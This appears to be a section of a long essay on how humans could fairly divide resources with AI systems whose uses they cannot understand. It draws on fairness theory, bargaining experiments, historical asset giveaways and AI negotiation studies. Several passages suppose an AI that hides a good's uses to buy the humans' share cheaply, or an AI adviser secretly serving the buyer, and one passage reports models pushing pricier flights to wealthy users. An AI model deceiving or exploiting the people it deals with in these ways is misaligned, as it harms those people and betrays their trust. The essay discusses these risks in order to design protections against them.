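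Working time causes this trouble partly because its owner can also enjoy it as rest. Ore and most forms of energy, by contrast, are useful only for making other things. *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors* (Kranich, 2017) shows that if every input has to go into production, efficient and envy-free allocations exist under standard assumptions. Kranich nevertheless argues that the absence of envy is the wrong standard of fairness for such economies. That seems right for humans and AIs at least, because comparing what each side consumes doesn't show who owned the materials or who did the work.

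### Equal resources or equal abilities to use them

Philosophers disagree about whether people who own equal resources are equal in the way that matters. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *What Is Equality?* (1981) that they are, if one counts resources properly. He imagined shipwrecked immigrants who each receive the same number of clamshells and bid them for everything on their island, until nobody prefers anyone else's purchases to their own. The result is again a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, with clamshells as the income.

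Dworkin applies his envy test to whole lives. If one immigrant works his plot from dawn to dusk, the others may want his harvest, but they have a complaint only if they would also have accepted his work. An immigrant who was willing to work as hard but lacks the talent does have a complaint.

Dworkin's remedy is for the state to tax and compensate people according to how much insurance they would have bought against lacking a talent, had they known the odds but not who would lack it. This insurance would be hard to work out for humans who can't use B. They would need to know the odds that B would turn out valuable and that they would be unable to use it, and they can't estimate those odds if they are unaware of B's uses.

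He rejects equalizing welfare because some people are expensive to satisfy. One of his characters, Louis, sets out to acquire a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, and equal welfare would then require everyone else to pay for them. The problem could be much worse with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Equal welfare would entitle that mind to almost nothing and a mind designed to be hard to please to nearly everything, whereas a physical share gives nobody a reason to redesign their own wants.

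In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that resources matter because of what people can do with them, which varies from person to person. A bicycle gives mobility only to someone who can ride it. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what each person is able to do or be.

By that standard, humans who own half of B but can't use any of it are not the AI's equals, and giving them more of B wouldn't help. They might need lessons, or machines they could operate themselves. This is the strongest criticism of a purely physical share, but it is hard to turn into a rule for dividing goods. Comparing the two sides' capabilities requires knowing what B makes possible, and the humans chose a physical share because they don't know that.

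Dworkin replied in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that Sen's view is unstable. If the capabilities that people should have equally include the capability to be happy, Sen's view becomes equality of welfare. Dworkin thought that if they don't, it is much the same as his own view, because he already counted health and talent as personal resources.

The economist John Roemer used that last point against Dworkin in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986). Suppose two people eat the same food and one enjoys it more. We can say that their tastes differ, or that they have the same tastes but different amounts of some internal substance, such as endorphins, that turns food into enjoyment. If internal abilities count as resources, so does this substance. The two are then identical people with unequal resources, and making up the difference means giving more food to the one with less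 of the substance until both are equally happy.

Roemer's theorem makes this precise. A rule must equalize welfare if it works for every possible set of preferences and meets four further conditions:

- It is efficient.
- It treats identical people identically.
- It makes nobody worse off when there is more to share.
- It gives the same answer whether one counts certain goods as things to divide or as fixed traits of the people who hold them.

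The fourth condition allows differences in enjoyment to count as differences in resources. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied in the same year that defenders of equal resources need not accept Roemer's conditions. Roemer's argument also removes a distinction that Dworkin had drawn. Dworkin held that a taste people are glad to have is part of who they are, and that only a craving they would rather be without resembles a handicap.

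Humans who rely on physical shares need a line like this. If Roemer were right, a fair division of B would depend on how much welfare each side could get from it, and the humans don't know that even for themselves. They can avoid this problem by dividing only B and not the ability to benefit from it, but then they have no answer to Sen.

### Digital minds that get more from each unit

Humans and AIs could differ far more in their ability to benefit from resources than humans differ from one another. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list nine ways digital minds might become one. Such minds could cost less to keep alive, think thousands of times faster, or feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Because the nine ways fit different theories of what makes a life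 go well, Shulman and Bostrom think at least one of them will probably produce super-beneficiaries.

In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The table shows how much energy each side would get under several rules if only years of life mattered.

| Rule | Humans' share | Digital minds' share | Years of life, compared with the most possible |
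|---|---|---|---|
| Equal physical shares | 50% | 50% | 50.4% |
| Equal total years of life | 99.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Most years of life | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shulman and Bostrom's compromise | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The digital minds' efficiency at turning resources into welfare is a reason to give them almost nothing if the aim is equal welfare, and everything if the aim is to maximize total welfare. Neither side envies the other under equal physical shares, but a digital mind could still object that it could produce more welfare with the humans' half. An envy test won't detect this objection because it isn't envy in the formal sense.

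Shulman and Bostrom find the compromise described earlier attractive when nobody knows which moral theory is correct or who will hold power. It is harder to keep to once the digital minds exist and each can argue that a day of human life takes as many resources to support as a year or more of its own. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept the same arrangement among minds that aren't digital. They note that people already think it acceptable to protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos and the British royal family.

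### When bargainers learn what the goods are worth to each other

Two parties who don't know each other's valuations may agree to take equal numbers of units because that is the only equality they can both see. Experiments with money show what can happen when parties learn more.

In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) asked pairs of players to divide lottery tickets. A player who got 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal prize, and otherwise won nothing. If the two couldn't agree in time, neither won anything. They bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and each person played four games against different opponents. In two of the games, both prizes were $1. In the other two, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. In one game of each kind, one player could not take more than 60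 percent of the tickets. When the prizes differed, this limit applied to the player with the larger prize.

Some players knew only their own prize, and others knew both prizes. The table gives the results from *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982). Each figure is the first player's average lead, in percentage points of the tickets.

| Prizes (first player, second player) | Limit on second player | Each knew only their own prize (8 pairs) | Each knew both prizes (11 pairs) |
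|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 2.5 | 21.6 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally, even when one prize was three times the other. An exactly equal split gives expected winnings of about $0.63 and $1.88. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got more of the tickets, by 34.6 percentage points. That is a split of about 67 to 33, which gives expected winnings of roughly $0.84 and $1.23. A 75 to 25 split would have made expected winnings equal.

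Learning the other player's prize didn't change anyone's own prize or how much they wanted it. John Nash's theory of bargaining, which uses only each player's own preferences, therefore predicts equal tickets in all four games. The informed players divided the tickets unequally because they also compared how much money each side could win.

In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf replaced the tickets with chips. Some pairs divided 100 chips that were worth one cent each to one player and three cents each to the other. When both players knew this, they split the chips about 68 to 32 on average, which gave the one-cent player 68 cents and the three-cent player 97 cents. When each knew only their own rate, the average split was exactly equal, so the one-cent player made 50 cents and the three-cent player made $1.50.

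In another game, players could choose equal numbers of chips or equal fractions of the most each could have had. Each chip that went to the second player meant two fewer for the first. Nash's theory predicts 75 chips for the first player and 37.5 for the second, which is half of each player's maximum. Players who didn't know each other's rates again settled close to 50 chips each, so they preferred equal numbers even though the first player got a smaller fraction of the maximum than the second did.

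People seem to compare their earnings more strongly when they bargain face to face. Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen had ten pairs each divide 60 chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. Both players knew the values, and all ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each made 40 cents.

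The outcome also depends on which player has the information. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of what each player knew. Players moved away from equal tickets mainly when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, plausibly because that player gains from the comparison.

By the formal definition, none of these players had reason to envy the other's share under an equal split. To someone whose chips are worth one cent each, the other player's 50 chips are worth 50 cents, the same as their own. An equal split stayed envy-free after the players learned each other's values, but many of them no longer accepted it as fair. Humans who hold half of B could likewise have no envy by this definition and still feel cheated when they see how much more the AI gets from its half.

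### Which kind of equality each side prefers

Once both standards are available, people tend to choose the one that favors them. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) tested this in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers in developed economies typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the money, according to Cooper and Kagel (2013) in *Other-Regarding Preferences*.

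Kagel and colleagues had players bargain over chips that were worth three times as much to one side as to the other, and varied who knew the exchange rates. Splitting 100 chips equally would give one side three times as much money, while splitting the money equally would require giving 75 chips to the side whose chips were worth less. Offers generally reflected the definition of fairness that favored the proposer, which was an equal count if the proposer's chips were worth more and equal money if they were worth less. Responders were also significantly more likely to reject an unequal split of the money if the proposer had intended it than if a comparable split was clearly unintentional.

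Humans and AIs could disagree about what makes a division fair. If the AI gets more from each unit, the humans can argue for equal benefits, and the AI can argue for equal units or for the greatest total benefit. If they agreed on equal units in advance, each side could hold the other to that standard, but a side that later preferred another standard would have a reason to reopen the agreement.

High stakes alone don't seem to make people give up on fairness. Cooper and Kagel describe ultimatum games in the Slovak Republic in which the largest sums equaled three months' wages, and the average offer fell only from 45 to 43 percent. A larger difference between these experiments and a division with AI is that the subjects could compare their payoffs in money, whereas humans and AIs may have no common unit for what they get out of B.

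### Envy that ignorance hides

Under adjusted winner, the humans who held 10/11 of A envied nobody until they learned what B could do. It seems more sensible to say that their bundle was already the worse one than that the division became unfair when they learned this. If the division were fair as long as both sides were content, an AI could keep it fair by hiding B's uses, and anyone who explained those uses to the humans would make it unfair.

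Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, show that people readily accept unequal terms when they can't recognize them as unequal. In their experiment, 374 people played 30 rounds as buyers or sellers. A good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30. The buyer made a single offer, which the seller could accept or reject.

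In the last ten rounds, sellers received 39 percent of the possible gains when both sides knew the value and the cost, and 34.5 percent when only the buyer knew both. Buyers who valued the good at 90 lowered their offers by nearly seven units when sellers couldn't see that value, so that they looked like buyers who valued it at 70. Sellers overestimated how many low offers came from buyers with low values. They rejected about one offer in nine in both conditions, so no one could tell from the rejection rate that sellers were getting worse terms.

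A defender of the ignorant division can reply that fairness should depend on what people knew at the time, so if neither side knew what B was for, the AI was merely lucky. Many people seem to judge this way. In the same experiment, sellers with high costs who didn't know the buyer's value were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer didn't know the sellers' costs either. But some people care about the outcome regardless of intent. Cooper and Kagel describe a game by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which 18 percent of responders rejected a split of eight to two even though the proposer had no other option.

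The AI cannot appeal to shared ignorance if it already understood B when the two sides divided the goods. In that case its advantage was not luck, and both views would count the division as unfair. Humans who discover B's value decades later may be unable to prove what the AI knew at the time. If they already own half of B, they can share in its value without that proof.

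## What happens when the party that understands less sells its share?

The humans share in B's value only while they own some of B. Suppose that after an equal split they still value all of A at 90 points and all of B at 10. Their half of B then seems to them to be worth 5 points, the same as 5/90 of A, so they would trade it for slightly more than 5.6 percent of A. The AI could offer much more, because half of B is worth 40 points to it and its entire half of A is worth only 10.

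If the AI bargains well, the humans end up with about 55.6 percent of A and no B. They later learn that A is worth 10 points to them and B is worth 90, which makes their holding worth about 5.6 points. They had 50 points before the sale, and adjusted winner left them with 9.1. Adjusted winner divides the apparent gains equally, whereas a seller facing a single buyer may get no more than the least they would accept.

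Tougher bargaining wouldn't rescue the humans. Their half of B is worth 45 true points, and all the A in existence is worth 10.

Doubts about B help only partly. If the humans rated B at 60 and A at 40, they would want 1.5 percent of A for each percent of B. The AI could then use its half of A to buy two thirds of their B, leaving them with 25 points. They would refuse every trade of B for A only if they thought B was worth at least four times as much as A, as the AI does.

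### Why an offer is evidence

A market suffers from *adverse selection* when the better-informed side decides which deals go through, so that those deals are worse than average for the other side. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price and the owners of good cars keep them. When the buyer knows more, the buyer takes the good items and leaves the poor ones with their owners.

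Suppose the humans own a deposit that will turn out to be worth v points to them and 1.5v to the AI. The AI knows v. The humans know only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They might ask for 50 points, the average value. The AI would agree only if v were at least 33.3, and the deposits it bought would be worth 66.7 to the humans on average, so they would lose 16.7 points per sale. At any price p up to 150, their average gain per sale is

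p − ½(p/1.5 + 100) = ⅔p − 50.

The humans break even on average at a price of 75. Their average gain is highest at 112.5, which the AI would pay only a quarter of the time. If the deposit were worth the same to both sides, the humans would lose on average at every price below 100. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result that rational traders will not trade if the goods are already allocated efficiently and the traders differ only in what they know.

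People find this reasoning hard even when they know the odds. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman tested the reverse case, in which the buyer knows less, in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1985). Subjects bid for a company whose value to its owner was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knew that value, but the company was worth 50 percent more to the bidder. An owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. Its average value is then 30 to the owner and 45 to the bidder, who has paid 60. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason, but most subjects bid between 50 and 75.

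Humans selling an unknown good can't do the calculation, because they have no upper limit to use in place of 100. But if an AI that understands B wants to buy it, they can still infer that B is probably worth more than they thought.

That evidence is stronger if the two sides would use B for similar things. An AI might want Jupiter for raw material that the humans might never need, and they would then miss a good trade by refusing to sell. The AI can also hide how much it wants to buy, as the informed buyers did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

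### When stronger and weaker AIs negotiate for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model Claude asked 69 employees what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents, each with a $100 budget, then haggled for them with no human involvement. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

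For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers using Haiku. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People using Opus also completed about two more deals each than people using Haiku.

The people with the weaker model barely noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference chance could easily explain. These people could at least compare two outcomes, which someone who has made a single bad deal usually cannot do.

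Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up in which employees traded books, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the weaker side in simulated negotiations lost more when it was selling. AI buyers and sellers bargained over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations between two copies of a strong model, weak sellers facing a strong buyer got 9.5 percent less on average, and the worst got 14 percent less. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid only 1 or 2 percent more. Some buyers revealed their budgets when asked and then agreed to pay more than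 the retail price. An AI that learned how much the humans value B could similarly start its offers just above 5.6 percent of A.

Other experiments also found gaps between models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 24 percent of the available gains as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 73 percent as a seller. Slow bargaining can also leave both sides worse off. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time, but they haggled for so long that they kept only 66 percent of the possible gains. Perfectly rational bargainers would have kept 96 percent.

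A negotiator who knows what the other side wants may still not gain an advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told AI negotiators their partner's preferences. The agents understood the information but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms.

That is a weakness of particular models, and nobody should count on a superintelligence sharing it. The experiments may also understate the danger to the humans, because the people in Project Deal understood the use of goods such as a bicycle and had named their own prices.

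### Russian vouchers

In October 1992, Russia began the largest modern experiment in giving people equal, saleable claims to things they could not value. The government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles for a fee of 25 rubles. Nearly all of the country's 148 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. The program ended in mid-1994.

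A physical share would have given each person the same fraction of every company. Citizens instead received equal numbers of vouchers and chose what to buy with them, at prices that depended on other bids, while workers and managers could buy much of their own firms on special terms. Citizens therefore had to judge companies even if they never sold their vouchers.

Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who helped design Russia's voucher program, report in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that vouchers traded for between about $4 and $20. The auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion. The journalist Paul Klebnikov reports in *Godfather of the Kremlin* (2000) that Gazprom, the gas monopoly, was worth about $230 million at auction prices and about $40 billion at its stock price in August 1997.

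Not everyone who sold early was necessarily ignorant. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny attribute the low prices largely to fear that managers, workers and officials would keep the profits from outside shareholders, as they often did. August 1997 was also near the top of the market, and Russian share prices fell by more than 90 percent over the following year or so.

By the early 2000s, 22 owners accounted for roughly 40 percent of sales and employment in the Russian industries that Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky studied in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005). Voucher sales were only part of the reason. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995, in which the government handed large stakes in oil and metals companies to a few well-connected banks at low prices.

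### Allotment under the Dawes Act

The United States tried a waiting period on sales. The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, let the president break up reservations that tribes had held in common. The head of a family was to get 160 acres and a single adult 80. The government would hold each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which any sale by the owner was void. The government opened much of the remaining land to settlers.

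Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, told Congress that year that about 60 million of the lost acres were land that tribes had ceded or that the government had sold as "surplus". Individual owners had never held that land, so the trust period could not protect it. Most of the rest was allotted land that owners or their heirs lost.

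Many of those owners lost their land before the 25 years were over. In 1902 Congress allowed heirs to sell inherited allotments, and in 1906 it let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged competent. From 1917 officials used that power on a large scale and gave full title to many people who had not asked for it. Full title made the land taxable and easy to mortgage. The Meriam Report, published in 1928 as *The Problem of Indian Administration*, found that many owners had soon lost their land through sales, debts or unpaid taxes.

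A waiting period is meant to give owners time to learn. Under the Dawes Act, the government decided when they had learned enough, while settlers who wanted the land could lobby Congress and the officials who made that decision.

### The Alaska settlement

Congress tried a different arrangement in the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. Alaska Natives gave up their remaining land claims for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The land went to 12 regional corporations and some 200 village corporations, and each eligible person received 100 shares in a regional corporation. Nobody could sell or pledge those shares for 20 years.

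As the deadline approached, many Alaska Natives feared losing control of the corporations and their land. The Canadian judge Thomas Berger recorded their testimony in *Village Journey* (1985). In 1988 Congress changed the law so that the ban on selling shares would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it, and no regional corporation's shareholders have done so. The owners now decide whether to end the protection, whereas under the Dawes Act it expired unless the government renewed it, and officials could remove it from people who wanted to keep it.

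The act also dealt with the problem that valuable minerals might all lie in one region. Under section 7(i), a regional corporation must divide 70 percent of its revenue from timber and minerals among all 12 regions according to the number of Natives enrolled in each. Suppose the regions had equal enrollment and one earned $100 million from a mine. Each region would receive about $5.8 million of the shared $70 million, and the region with the mine would also keep the other $30 million, for a total of about $35.8 million. NANA, the corporation in the northwest, has shared more than $1 billion under this rule, mostly from the Red Dog zinc mine.

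Sharing revenue partly solves the problem of land that differs from place to place. Nobody had to know in 1971 where the zinc was or what it would be worth, and the region that developed the mine still kept about a third of the revenue. But the regions spent years in court over which revenue counted, and an AI with complicated accounts could make that question much harder to settle.

The ban on selling shares did not prevent bad business decisions. In *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"* (2001), the economist Stephen Colt found that the regional corporations lost most of their original cash endowment in business ventures during the first two decades. The corporations could also sell land. Because the original law gave shares only to people alive when it passed, children born later had to inherit shares or wait for a corporation to issue new ones.

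### Ignorance, poverty, fraud and coercion

Owners in these histories lost property for several reasons, which call for different remedies, though critics of saleable shares sometimes treat the histories as proof that people sell because they don't know what they own.

| Cause | Example | Would knowing the value have helped? | Would a ban on private sales have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A voucher holder who can't tell Gazprom from a failing factory | Yes | Partly, because the holder still has to choose a company |
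| Poverty | A family that sells a voucher to buy food | Only by getting a better price | It keeps the asset but leaves the family hungry |
| Fraud | An investment fund that takes vouchers and disappears | Often not | Only if the ban covers transfers to funds |
| Coercion | "Surplus" reservation land opened to settlers | No | No |

Poverty could matter less in a division with AI. If everyone received a large dividend, as in the Plan A scenario, nobody would have to sell their share to pay rent. But the sellers' ignorance could matter much more. Russians could in principle have found out how much gas Gazprom had, and settlers and Native Americans both knew that land could grow wheat. In neither case did the buyer know of a use that the sellers could not have understood even after an explanation, as an AI might.

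### The dispute over selling galaxies

In a July 2026 essay on LessWrong, the critic of Plan A argued that people should not be able to sell the claims to space that they receive in that scenario. The critic mainly worries that if people can trade these claims for assets on Earth, those who are rich when superintelligence arrives will end up with most of the universe, and so with the longest lives. The critic proposes *inalienable shares*, which owners may use but not sell, pledge or give away, and would also forbid thousand-year leases. Existing law contains similar limits, such as the bans on selling organs and on signing away Social Security benefits.

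The seller's ignorance adds a reason that the critic does not rely on. Someone who sells a galaxy in 2040 is also selling the uses that people will discover for it over the next billion years.

UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the same scenario, doubts that most people would sell. Giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market with capital, and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Some owners will also want to keep their shares for religious or personal reasons.

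UmamiCuboid's point about money is weaker than it looks, because the price usually falls when many people sell at once. All the private wealth in the world is very roughly $500 trillion, or about $60,000 per person. Buyers could not pay everyone a million dollars, but many people would accept far less for something they never expect to see, as Russians did for their vouchers. UmamiCuboid makes a stronger point about well-off people who have their own reasons to keep a claim.

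The stronger objection to a ban is that it stops useful trades. Someone who wants to live near friends might gladly exchange a distant galaxy for a few nearby stars. The scenario describes even a waiting period as somewhat paternalistic. The critic replies that we already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery, and that few resources would lie idle because owners could have them mined and the output sent home. Mining wouldn't help the owner of a galaxy from which nothing can return to Earth, and that owner may have the most to gain from a swap.

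In the running example, how much the humans lose from a ban on selling depends on whether they are right that B is worth little to them. Suppose the AI offers its entire half of A for their half of B. If A is worth 90 points to the humans and B is worth 10, accepting raises their total from 50 to 90. If the values are reversed, accepting lowers it from 50 to 10. They should therefore sell only if they are more than 50 percent sure that they are right. If the AI offers only 28 percent of A, they should be more than about 68 percent sure. If it offers 5.6 percent, they should never sell, because they gain nothing even if they are right. People who know that B may have uses they haven't thought of can hardly be 68 percent sure, though they might be for a familiar good.

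Land that owners cannot freely sell also tends to be used less productively. In *Land Tenure and Agricultural Productivity on Indian Reservations* (1992), Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck estimated that farmland the government held in trust for individuals produced 30 to 40 percent less per acre than land with full title, partly because owners could not easily borrow against it. Part of the gap may exist because buyers took the best land first.

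Inheritance can make an inalienable share nearly useless. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre allotment that had 439 owners after a few generations. The owner of the smallest interest was due one cent every 177 years. The land earned $1,080 a year and cost an estimated $17,560 to administer.

### Waiting periods and leases

A waiting period protects the humans only if they learn what B is for before it ends. Nobody can set the right length in advance for an unknown good. If the humans have to wait 25 years and B's uses become clear after 40, they may sell everything in year 26.

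Letting the humans sell their share only in stages avoids making everything depend on one date. Suppose they may sell a tenth of their B now and another tenth every ten years. If they sell each time at the lowest price they would accept and discover B's uses after 25 years, they will have made three sales and will still own 35 percent of all B. They will have about 36.7 true points, compared with 5.6 if they had sold everything at once. If the discovery takes a century, selling in stages gives them almost no protection.

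A lease lets the AI use B at once and returns it to the humans later. Under the rules in the Book of Leviticus, farmland went back to the seller's family every fiftieth year, and its price depended on how many harvests remained until then, so a sale was in effect a lease. Humans who lease B for too little lose some income, but they can ask for more when the lease ends. By then they may have seen what the AI built with B.

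Leasing works for land, orbits and sunlight, but not for fuel, because an AI that fuses leased hydrogen can't return it. A returned good may also have lost what made it valuable, like uranium stripped of its uranium-235. A very long lease is effectively a sale, so someone would have to limit the length of leases.

Humans could combine these rules with a ban on selling unfamiliar goods. They could trade houses, farms and ordinary fuel freely, and could lease but not sell resources whose uses are still being discovered. The line would be hard to draw, because a familiar fuel such as hydrogen could turn out to have an unfamiliar use.

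### Trustees

Banning all sales doesn't require anyone to judge what B is worth, but blocking only the bad ones does, and humans who could make that judgment wouldn't need protection. The usual solution is to appoint a trustee, who manages property for its owner and must act in the owner's interest. The humans would then have to trust the trustee's judgment of what B is worth, and they took a physical share so that they wouldn't have to trust anyone else's.

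In 1906 the Osage of Oklahoma kept the oil under their reservation in common ownership, and each of 2,229 members received an equal share of the income, called a headright. David Grann describes in *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) how headrights made the Osage very rich when oil production boomed. But courts decided that many Osage could not manage money and appointed local white guardians, who had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. Outsiders could not buy headrights but could inherit them, and some murdered Osage relatives to do so.

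Honest trustees can also fail. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the US government because it could not account for the money from land it held in trust for individuals. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. Cobell and the other owners at least knew what a proper account would contain. If an AI trustee sold B, the humans could count what it received but might not know whether the price was good.

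A trustee that manages B is much more dangerous than one that only stops sales, because managing B requires knowledge that the humans lack and cannot check. If the trustee's only duty is to refuse every sale, the humans need only check that it still holds half of B.

### AI advisers

Humans could keep the decision and consult AI advisers. A capable adviser might recognize that 5.6 percent of A was a terrible price and explain some of B's uses well enough for the humans to see why. The humans would still depend on the adviser's competence, loyalty and knowledge of what they want, and experiments have found problems with each.

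AI models vary widely in how well they avoid bad deals. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test by Slobodan Manić in which nine AI models shopped for Christmas presents in catalogs that sometimes contained a fake bargain. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 60 percent of the time. Across all nine models, asking for the best value raised the rate from 19 to 53 percent. Models remarked that the offer looked suspicious in 315 cases, but bought the item anyway in 137 of them.

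A capable model can also work against its user. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes tests by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, in which eight of 13 models recommended more expensive products to richer users. Claude Opus 4.8 suggested flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy users than to poor ones. When users asked for the cheapest flight, that gap fell to $20, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that cost $208 more to the rich. Anyone can catch this error by looking up the fares, but the humans have no similar source for the value of B.

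An adviser also has to know its client. In Project Swap, agents chatted with each person for five minutes and then predicted how that person would rank ten books. They got 61 percent of the pairwise comparisons right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. A longer conversation would help with books, but no conversation can reveal a client's preferences about uses of B that the client has never imagined.

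People may not even choose the best adviser available. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users of AI agents as weighing decision quality against the effort saved. Project Deal suggests that users may not notice when the quality is low. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms a separate question about loyalty, which is how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

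The humans can limit the damage a bad adviser does by giving it only a veto, so that a sale of B needs both their consent and the adviser's. If the adviser is secretly working for the buyer, it will approve every sale, and the humans will be no worse off than if they had decided alone, provided they don't become less careful because an adviser is checking. If it is incompetent, it may block good trades, and the humans will keep the half of B they started with. Several advisers from rival developers could each hold a veto, so that a bad sale would go through only if all of them were corrupt or mistaken. But each extra veto would also block more trades that the humans would later have been glad they made.

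## Should the claim be a fraction, a fixed amount or a stream of income?

The bans, leases and vetoes all assume that the humans own a fraction of B. An agreement could instead promise them a fixed number of tons, or part of the income that the AI earns from B. The choice matters most when nobody knows how much of the resource there is.

Suppose both sides expect a deposit to hold 100 tons of ore. A ton sells for $2 and costs $1 to mine, so the profit is $1 a ton. The humans could ask for half the ore or for the first 50 tons, or they could let the AI mine everything and ask for half the profit. The last column of the table shows what the claim on profit pays if the AI reports costs of $1.90 a ton.

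| Size of the deposit | Half the ore | First 50 tons | Half the profit, true costs | Half the profit, inflated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons, as expected | 50 tons | 50 tons | $50 | $5 |
| 1,000 tons | 500 tons | 50 tons | $500 | $50 |
| 50 tons | 25 tons | 50 tons | $25 | $2.50 |

If the deposit is small, the humans do best with the fixed amount, but they take the whole deposit and leave the AI nothing. If the AI was also counting on 50 tons, the two sides will argue about who bears the shortage. If the deposit is large, the fixed amount gives the humans 50 tons instead of the 500 they would have had under an equal split. Humans who suspect they have underestimated B should worry most about this case.

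A fixed number of tons at least gains value when the ore does. If a new use raises the profit on each ton from $1 to $10, 50 tons become worth $500 instead of $50, while a promise of $50 a year still pays $50.

### Promising more water than the river carries

Seven American states divided a river by fixed amounts in the Colorado River Compact of 1922. The compact split the river's basin in two. The Upper Basin lies mainly in Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and the Lower Basin mainly in Arizona, California and Nevada. Each basin received the use of 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,233 cubic meters.)

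These figures rested on an estimated average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. Those years were unusually wet, according to Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026). In 1944 the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year, which brought the total promised to 16.5 million. The river now supplies perhaps 12 million in a good year, and Colorado Politics' *With guidelines expiring, the feds release a draft plan* (2026) reports a federal estimate of 11.4 million by 2035.

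The compact also forbids the upper states to cause the flow into the Lower Basin to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. On the reading worst for the upper states, they must let 7.5 million acre-feet a year go by, plus half of Mexico's water, and can use only what remains. That leaves them 9.75 million acre-feet if the river carries 18 million, but only 3.75 million if it carries 12 million. If the river fell by a third in this way, the Upper Basin would lose more than 60 percent of its water and the Lower Basin would lose none. The upper states reply that drought and a warming climate have reduced the flow, so they have not caused the decline.

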